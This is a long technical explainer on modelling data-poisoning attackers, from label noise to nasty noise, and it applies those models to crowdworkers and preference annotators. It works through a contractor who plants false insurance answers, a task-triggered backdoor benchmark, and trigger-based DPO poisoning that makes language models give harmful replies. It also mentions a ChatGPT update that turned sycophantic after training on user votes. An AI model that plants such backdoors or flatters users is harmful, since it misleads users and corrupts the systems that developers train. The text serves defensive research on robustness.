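Blanc and Valiant acknowledge that practitioners may struggle to tell which definition of robustness fits their setting. It helps to ignore the models' names and list what the attacker can do. If the attacker can do something that a model does not allow, that model is ruled out.

### Six questions about the attacker

1. What can the attacker write? If they write inputs as well as labels, no label-noise model fits, from random classification noise up to nasty classification noise. If they can also delete or overwrite honest examples of their choice, Huber contamination and malicious noise don't fit either. Write permissions, contracts and change logs settle this question. In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its partners recommend an append-only record of changes, with each revision signed by the person who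 made it. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, is weaker evidence. New Zealand's cyber security centre and its partners warn in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* that it can't reveal changes made before publication.

2. Who decides which examples the attacker touches? If the attacker does, this rules out every model in which chance picks the examples, including malicious noise. The evidence is in the task assignment rules. A platform may hand out tasks at random but let workers skip them, and a worker who skips everything except wolves has chosen the examples.

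3. What does the attacker see beforehand? Seeing the honest data rules out the oblivious models, unless the learner subsamples or uses only statistics. Knowing the filters or the training method rules out nothing, because a worst-case guarantee already covers the corruption that a fully informed attacker would pick. This knowledge does matter in experiments, which test particular attackers. Graf and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker cannot see the developer's code or data but can run publicly released filters on the planted text first. Access logs and release schedules show what an attacker could have seen.

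4. Is the budget a fraction, a count or a whole source? The models in this list so far use a fraction, and certificates use a count. If the attacker controls a whole supplier, a fraction still describes the attack, but η has to equal the supplier's entire share, which can make the bound useless. Untrusted batches is then the better model. Delivery records, crawl records and lists of subcontractors settle the question.

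5. Do the corrupted examples depend on one another? If they do, random classification noise, class-conditional noise and Massart noise don't fit. Huber contamination and the agnostic model allow a shared plan, but each bad example must be a separate draw from it. Shared payment accounts, identical wording and matching mistakes are evidence of dependence.

6. Does the attacker want general damage or a specific behaviour? The answer rules out measures of success, not models. Average error is a reasonable measure of general damage but can miss a specific behaviour. Aims are hard to prove, so it is easier to ask what the attacker has the opportunity to do. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of test inputs as well as training data. Usage rules and access logs show who can submit inputs, and for a public chatbot that is everyone.

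Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that almost all of the literature examines inserted or substituted text, and they call deletion understudied.

### The weakest model that contains the attacker

When unsure which model fits, a developer should choose the weakest one that includes everything the attacker can do, and then check the measure of success separately. If the evidence doesn't answer a question, the safe answer is the one that gives the attacker more power.

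The weights in Blanc and Valiant's theorem also give a mechanical way to check whether a model covers an attacker. The average weight per example may not exceed 1, and an allowed change has a weight of 1/η, so at η = 1% the attacker can make at most one change per 100 examples. The agnostic model allows changes to labels but not to inputs, while nasty noise allows both at the same weight. An attacker who relabels 0.5% of the examples and rewrites another 0.5% is therefore outside the agnostic model but within nasty noise at 1%.

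| What the attacker can do | Weakest model that contains it |
|---|---|
| Mislabel by chance, at one rate | Random classification noise |
| Mislabel by chance, at a rate that depends only on the true class | Class-conditional noise |
| Mislabel by chance, at a rate that varies by input but stays below a fixed bound under one half | Massart noise |
| Choose whether to mislabel examples that chance assigns | Malicious classification noise |
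| Choose which labels to change, without seeing the sample | Agnostic model |
| Choose which labels to change, after seeing the sample | Nasty classification noise |
| Add whole examples, each drawn separately from a fixed plan | Huber contamination |
| Add whole examples planned as a set, without seeing later honest ones | Malicious noise |
| Add whole examples after seeing all the honest ones | Strong malicious noise |
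| Overwrite or delete chosen kinds of example, without seeing the sample | Total-variation noise |
| Overwrite or delete chosen examples, after seeing the sample | Nasty noise |
| Control everything from one or more sources | Untrusted batches |

Names vary between fields, so comparing definitions is safer. Statisticians call nasty noise "strong contamination", as in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024). Blanc, Lange and colleagues note that security researchers commonly use "data poisoning" for an adversary who sees the sample and then adds to it. A proof of robustness to "data poisoning" in that sense may not cover a vendor's employee who overwrites records.

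### A contractor who writes 1% of an instruction dataset

Suppose a developer is training a model to answer questions about home insurance. So that the theorems apply, every answer is yes or no, and some rule in the model class answers every question correctly. The dataset has 500,000 question-answer pairs. One contractor writes 5,000 of them (1%), both the questions and the answers. An insurer has secretly paid this contractor to make the model tell users that its policies cover flood damage, which they don't. Questions about this coverage make up 0.9% of what users ask.

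The contract and the upload log show that the contractor adds questions and answers but can't open anyone else's work. Because the contractor writes the questions, no label-noise model fits.

The contractor doesn't touch other people's examples, but the assignment rules still matter. If the developer had assigned all flood questions to this contractor, the dataset would have no honest answers about floods. The contractor's examples would have replaced honest ones on a chosen subject, which malicious noise does not allow. But every writer here covers every subject, so the other 495,000 examples are a fair sample.

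The contractor has seen the writing guidelines but none of the other examples. Blanc and Valiant describe this kind of adversary, who writes a fixed number of examples without seeing the honest ones and may plan them as a set. Examples planned as a set may not be independent draws, so Huber contamination doesn't quite fit. The weakest model in the table that fits is malicious noise. The budget is 1% of the examples, assuming the contractor doesn't also work under other names. Payment records can help to check this.

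At η = 1%, the limit under malicious noise is η/(1 − η), or about 1.01%. The contractor writes all 5,000 of its questions on flood cover and answers every one wrongly. The honest writers supply about 4,455 correct answers on flood cover, so the learner sees more wrong answers than right ones and adopts the insurer's version. Its average error is 0.9%, which satisfies the guarantee, but the contractor has still succeeded. As with the wolves, the developer would need a separate test with trusted answers.

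Suppose the developer gets one answer wrong by assuming that the contractor only answers questions assigned at random. The table then gives malicious classification noise, for which Sloan's theorem allows the same sample size as for random flips. With 1,000 candidate rules and a 5% chance of failure, Angluin and Laird's formula gives an error bound of 0.67% for 500,000 examples and about 0.21% for 5 million.

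That promise would be correct for the contractor the developer assumes, who would receive only about 45 of the 4,500 flood questions, but the real contractor can write 5,000. If the contractor still writes 1% of the larger dataset, the error stays at 0.9%, more than four times the promised limit, so collecting more data has made the guarantee look better without making the model safer.

### Reading a benchmark's assumptions

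The same questions help judge whether an experiment applies to a given attacker, since papers' terms are not a reliable guide. Fendley and colleagues found that some authors use "stealthiness" to mean that poison is hard to detect, while others mean that the attacker changes little of the data. They also note that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who resembles the contractor. The attacker adds 10 pairs of instructions and responses to a dataset of 1,000 honest ones, about 1% of the examples and 1.8% of the tokens. The attacker wants the model to mention a chosen year, animal, place or person whenever it does a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. The task itself is the only trigger. The attacker can't change the base model, the training algorithm or the order of the data.

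According to the table, this attack is malicious noise at about 1% if the attacker does not see the honest examples, which the stated threat model does not specify. In the best configuration for each model, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models, with a maximum of 91.5%. The chosen words appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

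Several details of the set-up limit what these figures mean for other developers:

- None of the honest examples belong to the target task, so the model learns that task only from the attacker. This matches a contractor with sole responsibility for a subject, not one whose colleagues also write about it.
- The headline figures come from the poem task, where average success was 38.8%. On two story-writing tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%.
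- Most runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. In a comparison of training methods, average success was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when training changed all the weights.
- The number of honest examples never varied, so the results can't show whether success depends on the count of poisoned examples or on their share.
- Sun and colleagues did not test any defences. They call the poisoned examples indistinguishable from honest ones, but in half of the main configurations the chosen word appeared in capital letters. A reviewer who sorted the data by task would also find all ten examples together.

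Other papers make assumptions that exclude the contractor. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies an attacker who can change only labels and wants to alter the prediction for one chosen input. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) allows an attacker who knows all the data and the model's parameters at every step and may replace examples arbitrarily, but it assumes that the order and batching of the examples stay fixed. Inserting new examples can push later ones into different batches, so the certificate does not automatically cover an attacker who adds data.

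### Common mistakes

The right model depends on how the data can be corrupted, not on whether anyone intends harm, though names like "malicious noise" can suggest otherwise. A spiteful worker who can only answer randomly assigned questions fits malicious classification noise, which a learner can overcome with enough data. Modeling a well-meaning vendor whose software accidentally overwrites every record on one subject may require total-variation noise, a much stronger model.

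The attacker's budget should count everything the attacker can submit before filtering, rather than only what remains afterward, because filtering can lower or raise the corruption rate. Suppose a filter deletes any two identical questions with opposite answers. An attacker who could see the insurance dataset might copy all 4,455 honest flood questions and reverse the answers. The filter would delete both versions of each question, so the remaining data would have a corruption rate of zero but no examples about floods. If a filter instead removes half of the honest examples and none of the contractor's, the rate rises from 1% to almost 2%.

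Workers who never meet can still make correlated errors, because they may follow the same misleading guideline or paste their questions into the same chatbot. Suppose three workers each get 10% of answers wrong and the developer takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if all three copy the same chatbot. The developer can check for this by including questions with known answers and counting how often two workers are both wrong. Two independent workers would both be wrong on about 1% of these questions, compared with 10% for two who copied the same chatbot.

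## Crowdworkers who submit false or careless labels

Crowdworkers label data in small online tasks, usually for a platform that divides a dataset among many people. A worker who only labels pictures can't change them, so one of the label-noise models should fit, and which one depends largely on why the labels are wrong. A careless worker wants to finish quickly, a fraudulent one wants pay for work they didn't do or weren't eligible to do, and a hostile one wants the labels to be wrong.

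### Spam, traded accounts and borrowed answers

The best-known case of fraud happened at the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal company documents, and *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) recounts its report. Scale was supposed to staff Bulba Experts, a programme to train Google's AI systems, with specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". A former queue manager said that nobody verified degrees and that Scale's staffing team once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team. Some workers whom Scale had caught came back through a VPN.

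Scale calls the story inaccurate and says it removed spam before anything reached customers. *AI Management* (2025) quotes a passage from *Inc.* that raises but does not settle the question of whether bad data reached Google. The documents are therefore evidence of what workers submitted, but the corruption rate in Google's training data can't be estimated from them.

Some workers also use other people's identities. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts for Outlier, a Scale subsidiary, and similar platforms. Outlier pays more for the same work in rich countries, so people elsewhere rent or buy accounts registered there and split the wage with the owner. One man who said he ran a team in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier says every contributor must pass identity verification and that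 it deactivates suspicious accounts.

Workers who use a false identity do not necessarily submit false labels. Another account user told AlgorithmWatch that platforms suspend accounts for poor work, which gives people who rent accounts a reason to work well. But one person may use many accounts, so counting accounts can overstate how many independent opinions a developer has bought.

Copying answers from a chatbot is probably more common than either practice. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models, and about a third of the 44 had noticed very similar answers from different workers. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in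 which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted doing so for open-ended questions. These figures come from writing tasks, and the rate may be lower when workers only have to click on a label.

Better-paid contractors also use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, and two said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which employed two of the three, says it removes anyone it catches doing this.

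Ordinary carelessness can spoil a large share of a small dataset. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. That raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

There is much less evidence of hostile workers. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. This is one anonymous account, and the number of ratings affected is unverified. None of the people in these reports describes workers coordinating to teach a model something false, so that threat remains hypothetical, unlike spam and copied answers, which are known problems.

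### The Dawid and Skene model

Most research on crowdsourcing uses a model of worker error that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, set out its assumptions for yes-or-no tasks. Each worker has two error rates, one for each true label, so a worker who misses 30% of dogs misses easy and hard dogs equally often. Given the true label, workers make mistakes independently of one another. In the one-coin version, each worker has a single error rate for both labels.

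If a platform sends each picture to one random worker, the Dawid–Skene model becomes class-conditional noise. Suppose half the workers mislabel 10% of dogs and the other half mislabel 50%. Every dog then has a 30% chance of getting the wrong label. The one-coin version becomes random classification noise in the same way. The flips on different pictures are nearly independent only if no single worker labels a large part of the dataset, because all of a worker's labels share one error rate.

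The model is useful mainly because a platform knows who gave each label. It can estimate each worker's error rate from how often workers agree, without knowing any true answers. Let e₁ and e₂ be two workers' error rates in the one-coin model. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂,

which can be rearranged to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

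Three workers give three such equations, and combining them isolates the first worker:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

If the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, the three pairs of workers agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of pictures. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives the correct e₁ of 10%, assuming the workers are better than chance.

### What a shared chatbot does to the estimates

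Now suppose that the first worker is careful and wrong 10% of the time, while the other two paste every question into the same chatbot, which is wrong 30% of the time. The careful worker agrees with each of them on 66% of pictures, but they always agree with each other. The formula now gives 0.32 × 0.32 / 1, or about 0.10, so the careful worker's estimated error rate is 34%. The estimated error rate for each copier is zero. In the one-coin model, the best way to combine votes is to weight each worker by ln((1 − e)/e), which is infinite when e is zero, so the platform would accept the chatbot's answer every time.

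The copying breaks the assumption that workers err independently once the true label is fixed. Colluding workers who agree on a wrong answer also break it. Even honest workers may not satisfy the model, because some items are harder than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 crowdworkers 20 texts each, half on which language models mostly agreed and half on which they mostly did not. The crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts where the models disagreed, which suggests that their error rates depend on more than the true label.

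A developer who can query a similar chatbot can correct for some of the copying. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) first collects the chatbot's answers, then considers only pictures to which it gave the same answer, say "dog". A worker scores a point for agreeing with another worker about the same picture and loses one for matching that worker's answer to a different picture in the group. A copier answers "dog" every time, so the points cancel. A worker who looked at the pictures agrees more often about the same picture than about different ones, so their score is positive.

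In tests on two datasets of subjective judgements, the conditions for catching simple copying held when the developer used the same chatbot as the workers, but the conditions for catching every kind of cheating did not. Zhang, Pang and colleagues conclude that catching a worker who first works out the right answer and then decides whether to report it may require a substantial number of verified answers.

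### Five labels per picture

Platforms often buy several labels for each item and keep the majority answer. Suppose a developer buys five labels for each of 3,000 pictures, and 20% of the 15,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%,

or about 174 pictures.

Workers who can choose which pictures they label can do far more damage with the same 3,000 wrong labels. The best plan is to put exactly three on each of 1,000 pictures, which gives a third of the dataset the wrong majority label. Two wrong labels on a picture would be outvoted by the three honest ones, and a fourth or fifth wouldn't change the result. If the platform accepts only one label per account on each picture, the plan needs three accounts, but one person may own them all.

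Copying from a shared chatbot falls between these cases. Suppose that 40% of workers copy a chatbot that is wrong about 20% of pictures, and the other workers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently. Each label then has a 52% chance of being wrong on pictures the chatbot gets wrong, and a 12% chance on pictures it gets right.

| How the 20% of wrong labels arise | Pictures with a wrong majority |
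|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5.8% |
| 40% of workers copy one chatbot | 11.9% |
| All workers copy one chatbot | 20% |
| Hostile workers choose their pictures | 33.3% |

### What random assignment takes away and what it leaves

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) have the platform assign each item to each worker independently, with the same small probability. If any worker or item has more than twice the intended number of assignments, the platform then removes some of them.

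If a fifth of the accounts in a large pool are hostile, random assignment gives each label a 20% chance of coming from one of them. Even if the hostile accounts collude perfectly and lie about everything, they hold a majority on only 5.8% of pictures. This prevents the attack that spoiled a third of the dataset. Random assignment doesn't help when workers use the same chatbot, because it makes mistakes on the same pictures whoever asks.

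Collusion can still hide the attack. One person running many accounts can see which pictures were assigned to three or more of them, mislabel only those pictures, and label the rest correctly. The majority label is still wrong for 5.8% of pictures, but only about 3.6% of the labels are wrong, and the honest workers who were outvoted look mistaken.

An attacker can also lie about only one subject. Suppose the hostile fifth lie about wolves, which are 2% of the pictures, and label everything else correctly. Each hostile worker's overall error rate is then 2%, lower than most honest workers'. If honest workers always recognise wolves, only 5.8% of wolves get a wrong majority label, and a learner with enough data will still label wolves correctly.

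The attack is more dangerous on items that honest workers find difficult. If they mistake a wolf for a dog 40% of the time, a randomly chosen label on a wolf is wrong with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. The majority of five labels is then wrong for about 54% of wolves, and more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. The majority is wrong more often than right once the honest error rate exceeds 37.5%. Without the liars, that threshold would be 50%.

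Random assignment gives no such protection if workers can skip tasks until a wolf appears. If the platform sends wolf tasks only to people who claim to know about wolves, much more than 20% of that smaller pool may be hostile. The Bulba programme required expertise, but according to the former queue manager, anyone could claim it.

### Theorems that allow arbitrary workers

Researchers have proved guarantees for crowds in which some workers may behave arbitrarily. In these results, the corruption rate η is the fraction of unreliable workers, not the fraction of unreliable labels.

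Steinhardt and colleagues consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the top tenth of a set of essays. Reliable workers make independent errors and on average rank the essays roughly as the manager would. Unreliable workers may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The algorithm searches for large groups of workers with similar tastes. The reliable workers form one such group, and there can be only a few others that large, so the manager can rate some essays personally and see which group agrees with those ratings.

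With high probability, the chosen essays are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones. If β is the fraction of essays the manager wants and there are as many essays as workers, the sufficient numbers of ratings are, up to constant factors,

1 / (β(1 − η)³ε⁴) from each worker,

ln(1/((1 − η)βε)) / (βε²) from the manager.

Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, but both are large. With η at 20%, and β and ε both at 10%, the formulas give about 195,000 ratings per worker and 4,800 by the manager, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues expect that the number per worker can be reduced.

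The manager's ratings are essential when most workers are unreliable, because the unreliable workers could behave exactly like honest workers who rank the essays in a different order. In that case, no one could tell from the workers' ratings alone which group was honest.

Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, aim to learn a rule from the labels. They assume that a fraction 1 − η of the workers are perfect, that the rest answer arbitrarily, and that the platform picks workers at random. Buying enough votes to make every label correct would cost more per picture as the dataset grew. Their algorithm avoids this by training as it collects labels:

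1. It buys many votes on each picture in a small sample and trains a rough rule.
2. It looks for the rough rule's mistakes in a larger sample by asking one worker at a time, and drops a picture once a majority agrees with the rule. If 70% of workers are perfect and the rule is right, this takes at most 2.5 labels on average. A second rule trains on a mixture in which half of the pictures are ones the first got wrong.
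3. A third rule trains on pictures where the first two disagree, and the three rules vote.

If three rules each have error p on their own kind of data, their majority vote has error at most 3p² − 2p³, which is 2.8% when p is 10%. When perfect workers are a clear majority, each worker needs to label only one picture, and the developer needs no trusted answers.

If perfect workers are a minority, the developer needs an expert to label at most 2/(1 − η) pictures, where 1 − η is the fraction of workers who are perfect. If only a quarter are perfect, the expert labels at most eight. Each time, the algorithm chooses a picture on which the workers disagree, then keeps only the workers who labeled it correctly.

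Knowing that the labels came from a crowd makes these results much stronger. If the platform instead collects one label per picture from a random worker and discards the workers' names, the result is malicious classification noise. A learner with unlimited computing time can overcome this noise, but Awasthi and colleagues note that finding efficient algorithms for it has long been an open problem, even for very simple classes.

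Real crowds may contain no perfect workers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time. Awasthi and colleagues show that without perfect workers, learning an accurate rule is as hard as agnostic learning. They can still identify the good workers if more than half have error at most ε and everyone else has error at least 4ε, because two good workers disagree on at most 2ε of pictures, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 3ε. But the worker who lies only about wolves has an error rate of 2%, and so counts as good when ε is 5%.

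Kleindessner and Awasthi don't require any worker to be perfect, but at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers must follow the one-coin model and be right more than half the time. In a crowd of 100, the other 48 may make any errors, even perfectly coordinated ones, as long as they don't react to the answers of the 52. The algorithm adds a term for coordination to the agreement equations and looks for a solution in which that term is zero within a large enough group of workers. It uses no trusted labels, and its estimates of the workers' error rates approach the true ones as the number of shared tasks grows.

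If exactly half the workers are reliable, two opposite solutions can fit the data equally well, each treating a different half as honest and the rest as colluding. The proven error bound also shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 256 times as many shared tasks. Because the honest majority must follow the one-coin model, honest workers could look like colluders if many of them mislabel hard pictures.

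Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, treat the table of agreement rates as a rank-one matrix with some arbitrarily corrupted entries and recover the original matrix. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents a method that can in principle tolerate a hostile majority, as long as the hostile workers do not see honest workers' answers.

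### Which model fits, and whether gold questions change it

The table gives the weakest model for each kind of worker when the developer keeps one label per picture. Modeling workers who also write the questions, like the insurance contractor, requires malicious noise instead.

| Worker | Model |
|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Random classification noise |
| Always gives the same answer | Class-conditional noise |
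| Makes more mistakes on hard pictures, or copies a shared chatbot | Massart noise if every picture is more likely to get a right label than a wrong one, otherwise the agnostic model |
| Lies at will about randomly assigned pictures | Malicious classification noise |
| Chooses which pictures to lie about | Agnostic model, or nasty classification noise if the worker sees the dataset first |

Platforms commonly test workers with gold questions, items with known answers mixed in with the real work. Suppose a worker must get at least eight of ten yes-or-no gold questions right. Someone who clicks at random passes 5.5% of the time, and a careful worker with a 5% error rate passes 99% of the time. The test therefore removes most random clickers and lowers η, but the errors of the workers who pass still follow the same model. Someone who clicks at random on 40 accounts has about an 89% chance of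 getting at least one through.

If the gold questions are a random sample, the worker who lies about wolves fails the test only when three or more of the ten show wolves, which happens less than once in a thousand tests. A worker who copies a chatbot's answers also passes if those answers are right, as they probably are when the questions are easy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes choosing test questions from examples on which annotators had agreed very closely. That is a sensible way to check whether someone has understood the instructions, but it leaves out the items where copied and honest answers differ most. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm instead uses expert answers for pictures on which the crowd disagrees.

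Hostile workers may also recognise gold questions, especially if they see the same ones from several accounts. A project's rules may leak too. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that journalists could use public links to open 85 Scale documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. A worker who answers every gold question honestly and lies elsewhere leaves both the model and η unchanged.

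A developer who suspects an attack on wolf labels can make all ten gold questions about wolves. A worker who lies about every wolf will then get none right. But if honest workers are wrong about 40% of wolves, only 17% of them will reach a pass mark of eight. Lowering the pass mark to three keeps about 99% of honest workers and still catches the liar, but only if the developer has guessed the right subject.

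## Preference annotators who lie about which answer is better

Gold questions work because someone knows the right answers, but preference annotators often judge pairs that have no agreed right answer, such as two replies to a worried parent that differ mainly in tone. Honest people also disagree about such pairs, so a dishonest choice is hard to spot.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a hidden score, called its reward. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, an honest annotator chooses A with probability

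σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

When the higher-reward reply leads by 1, an honest annotator chooses it 73% of the time and the lower-reward reply 27% of the time. With a lead of 3.5, the annotator chooses the higher-reward reply 97% of the time. The model already allows for this inconsistency, and corruption comes on top of it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model, which predicts each reply's reward from the comparisons. The language model then learns to write replies with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and reads rewards from the language model's own probabilities. Up to a term that is the same for both replies, the reward of a reply is

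β ln(probability now / probability before training),

where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training minimises −ln σ(reward of the chosen reply − reward of the rejected one), which makes chosen replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

### Robust DPO and independent flips

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume random classification noise, in which each preference label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that class-conditional noise adds nothing new here, because swapping the two replies also swaps the true label. So if the developer shuffles the order of the replies, an annotator who sometimes picks the first one without reading adds only random flips.

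Let L(A over B) be the DPO loss when the data show A as the winner. Robust DPO replaces it with

[(1 − η) L(A over B) − η L(B over A)] / (1 − 2η),

which is the earlier correction for class-conditional noise with equal rates. With n comparisons and d adjustable parameters, the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to

√(d/n) / (1 − 2η).

At a corruption rate η of 0.5%, the factor 1/(1 − 2η) is 1.01, so the error bound rises by about 1%, and 2% more data offsets this. At 40%, the factor is 5, and the learner needs 25 times as much data.

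The guarantee requires the learner to know the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice, but held-out comparisons from the same annotators may contain the same lies. Their bound on the final model's reward also requires coverage, meaning that the compared replies must vary in every feature that affects the reward. For example, a learner can't infer the value of politeness from comparisons between equally polite replies. The bound applies to log-linear models, which score replies by a weighted sum of fixed features.

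Chowdhury and colleagues randomly reversed 40% of 10,000 comparisons of film reviews. After 1,000 training steps on this noisy data, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO trained on clean data also reached 0.99.

As with other labels, random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. Liang and colleagues show this for DPO, where a 20% flip rate reduces a 73% preference to 64%.

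### Flips chosen by score

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested attacker-chosen flips on 42,537 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset about harmless replies. The simulated attacker trained a model on the clean comparisons with DPO, then reversed the choices where that model scored the preferred reply furthest above the rejected one. In the main attack, the attacker also added a trigger to the end of each affected prompt, so that the final model would give harmful replies whenever the trigger appeared.

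The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. The other measure is how much the trigger changed the score from a reward model trained on clean data. On both measures, higher numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Comparisons poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random choice | GPT-4 rating, chosen by score | Reward-model score, random choice | Reward-model score, chosen by score |
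|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

By GPT-4's rating, about 212 chosen comparisons did as much damage as 1,700 random ones. By the other measure they did somewhat less.

Robust DPO's factor predicts only 1% extra error at this corruption rate, but the attack breaks its assumptions because the attacker chose which comparisons to flip and also edited the prompts. The edits matter a great deal, since corrupting a random 4–5% of comparisons also planted the backdoor, though the factor predicts about 10% extra error at that rate.

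Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. In Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, reversing a chosen 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%. At 50%, random flips leave no information about which reply is better, and the factor 1/(1 − 2η) is infinite. At 25%, the factor is only 2, so it badly understates the damage from chosen flips. But 25% of this dataset is more than 10,000 comparisons, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical for an attacker. Random flips with a trigger did more damage than chosen flips without one.

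To choose flips this way, an attacker needs the clean dataset and a model similar to the developer's. The top-scoring 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, but those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either. The attacker also needs access to the specific comparisons chosen. An annotator who ranked a random 0.5% of this dataset would receive only about one of the 212 highest-scoring comparisons.

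Pathmanathan and colleagues tried filtering out poisoned comparisons by their loss, which helped only partly. Removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned comparisons that the attacker had chosen by score, but few of those chosen at random.

### Annotators who rank and annotators who write prompts

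An annotator who only ranks replies can't plant a trigger in a prompt. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies such an attacker, who can reverse choices in a fixed dataset but can't add comparisons.

Some real jobs combine writing and judging. The writer who worked through Mercor wrote questions on one assignment and rated chatbot conversations on another. The clearest case is a public chatbot, where the same user writes the prompt and votes thumbs up or down on the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using those votes as a reward signal in a ChatGPT update.

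| What the annotator can do | Weakest model that contains it |
|---|---|
| Lie about pairs assigned at random | Malicious classification noise |
| Choose which pairs to lie about | Agnostic model, or nasty classification noise if the annotator sees the dataset first |
| Write new prompts and judge the replies | Malicious noise |
| See the dataset, edit chosen prompts and reverse the choices | Nasty noise |

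Random assignment gives close pairs little protection, just as it did for wolves that honest crowdworkers often mislabelled. If a fraction η of annotators always vote for the worse reply, the better one loses the majority whenever its reward lead is below

ln(1/(1 − 2η)).

At a corruption rate of 0.5%, this is a lead of 0.01, so the liars can reverse only near-ties. At 20%, it is 0.51, the same as the threshold in the crowdworker example.

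### Guarantees against chosen corruption

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues let the attacker inspect the whole dataset and change any fraction η of the comparisons, including the replies. They call this Huber contamination, but it is closer to nasty noise.

Their method fits the reward to the fraction 1 − η of comparisons that it explains best and sets the rest aside. It then considers every reward function close to that fit and picks the behaviour with the best worst-case result. How far this behaviour falls short of the best depends on what the clean data cover:

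- If the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space (uniform coverage), the shortfall is almost proportional to η.
- If the data cover the best behaviour well under a condition called the generalized coverage ratio, the shortfall is proportional to √η.
- Under another weak condition, a low relative condition number, their bound is proportional to the fourth root of η when η is small.

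At a corruption rate of 0.5%, these three quantities are 0.005, 0.07 and 0.27, before multiplying by constants that can be large. The second bound also grows with d^(3/2), where d is the number of features. With 100 features, one decision per task and the other constants set to 1, it is about 71. Rewards in this setting range from −10 to 10, so the shortfall can never exceed 20, and the bound is uninformative unless the corruption rate is below 0.04%.

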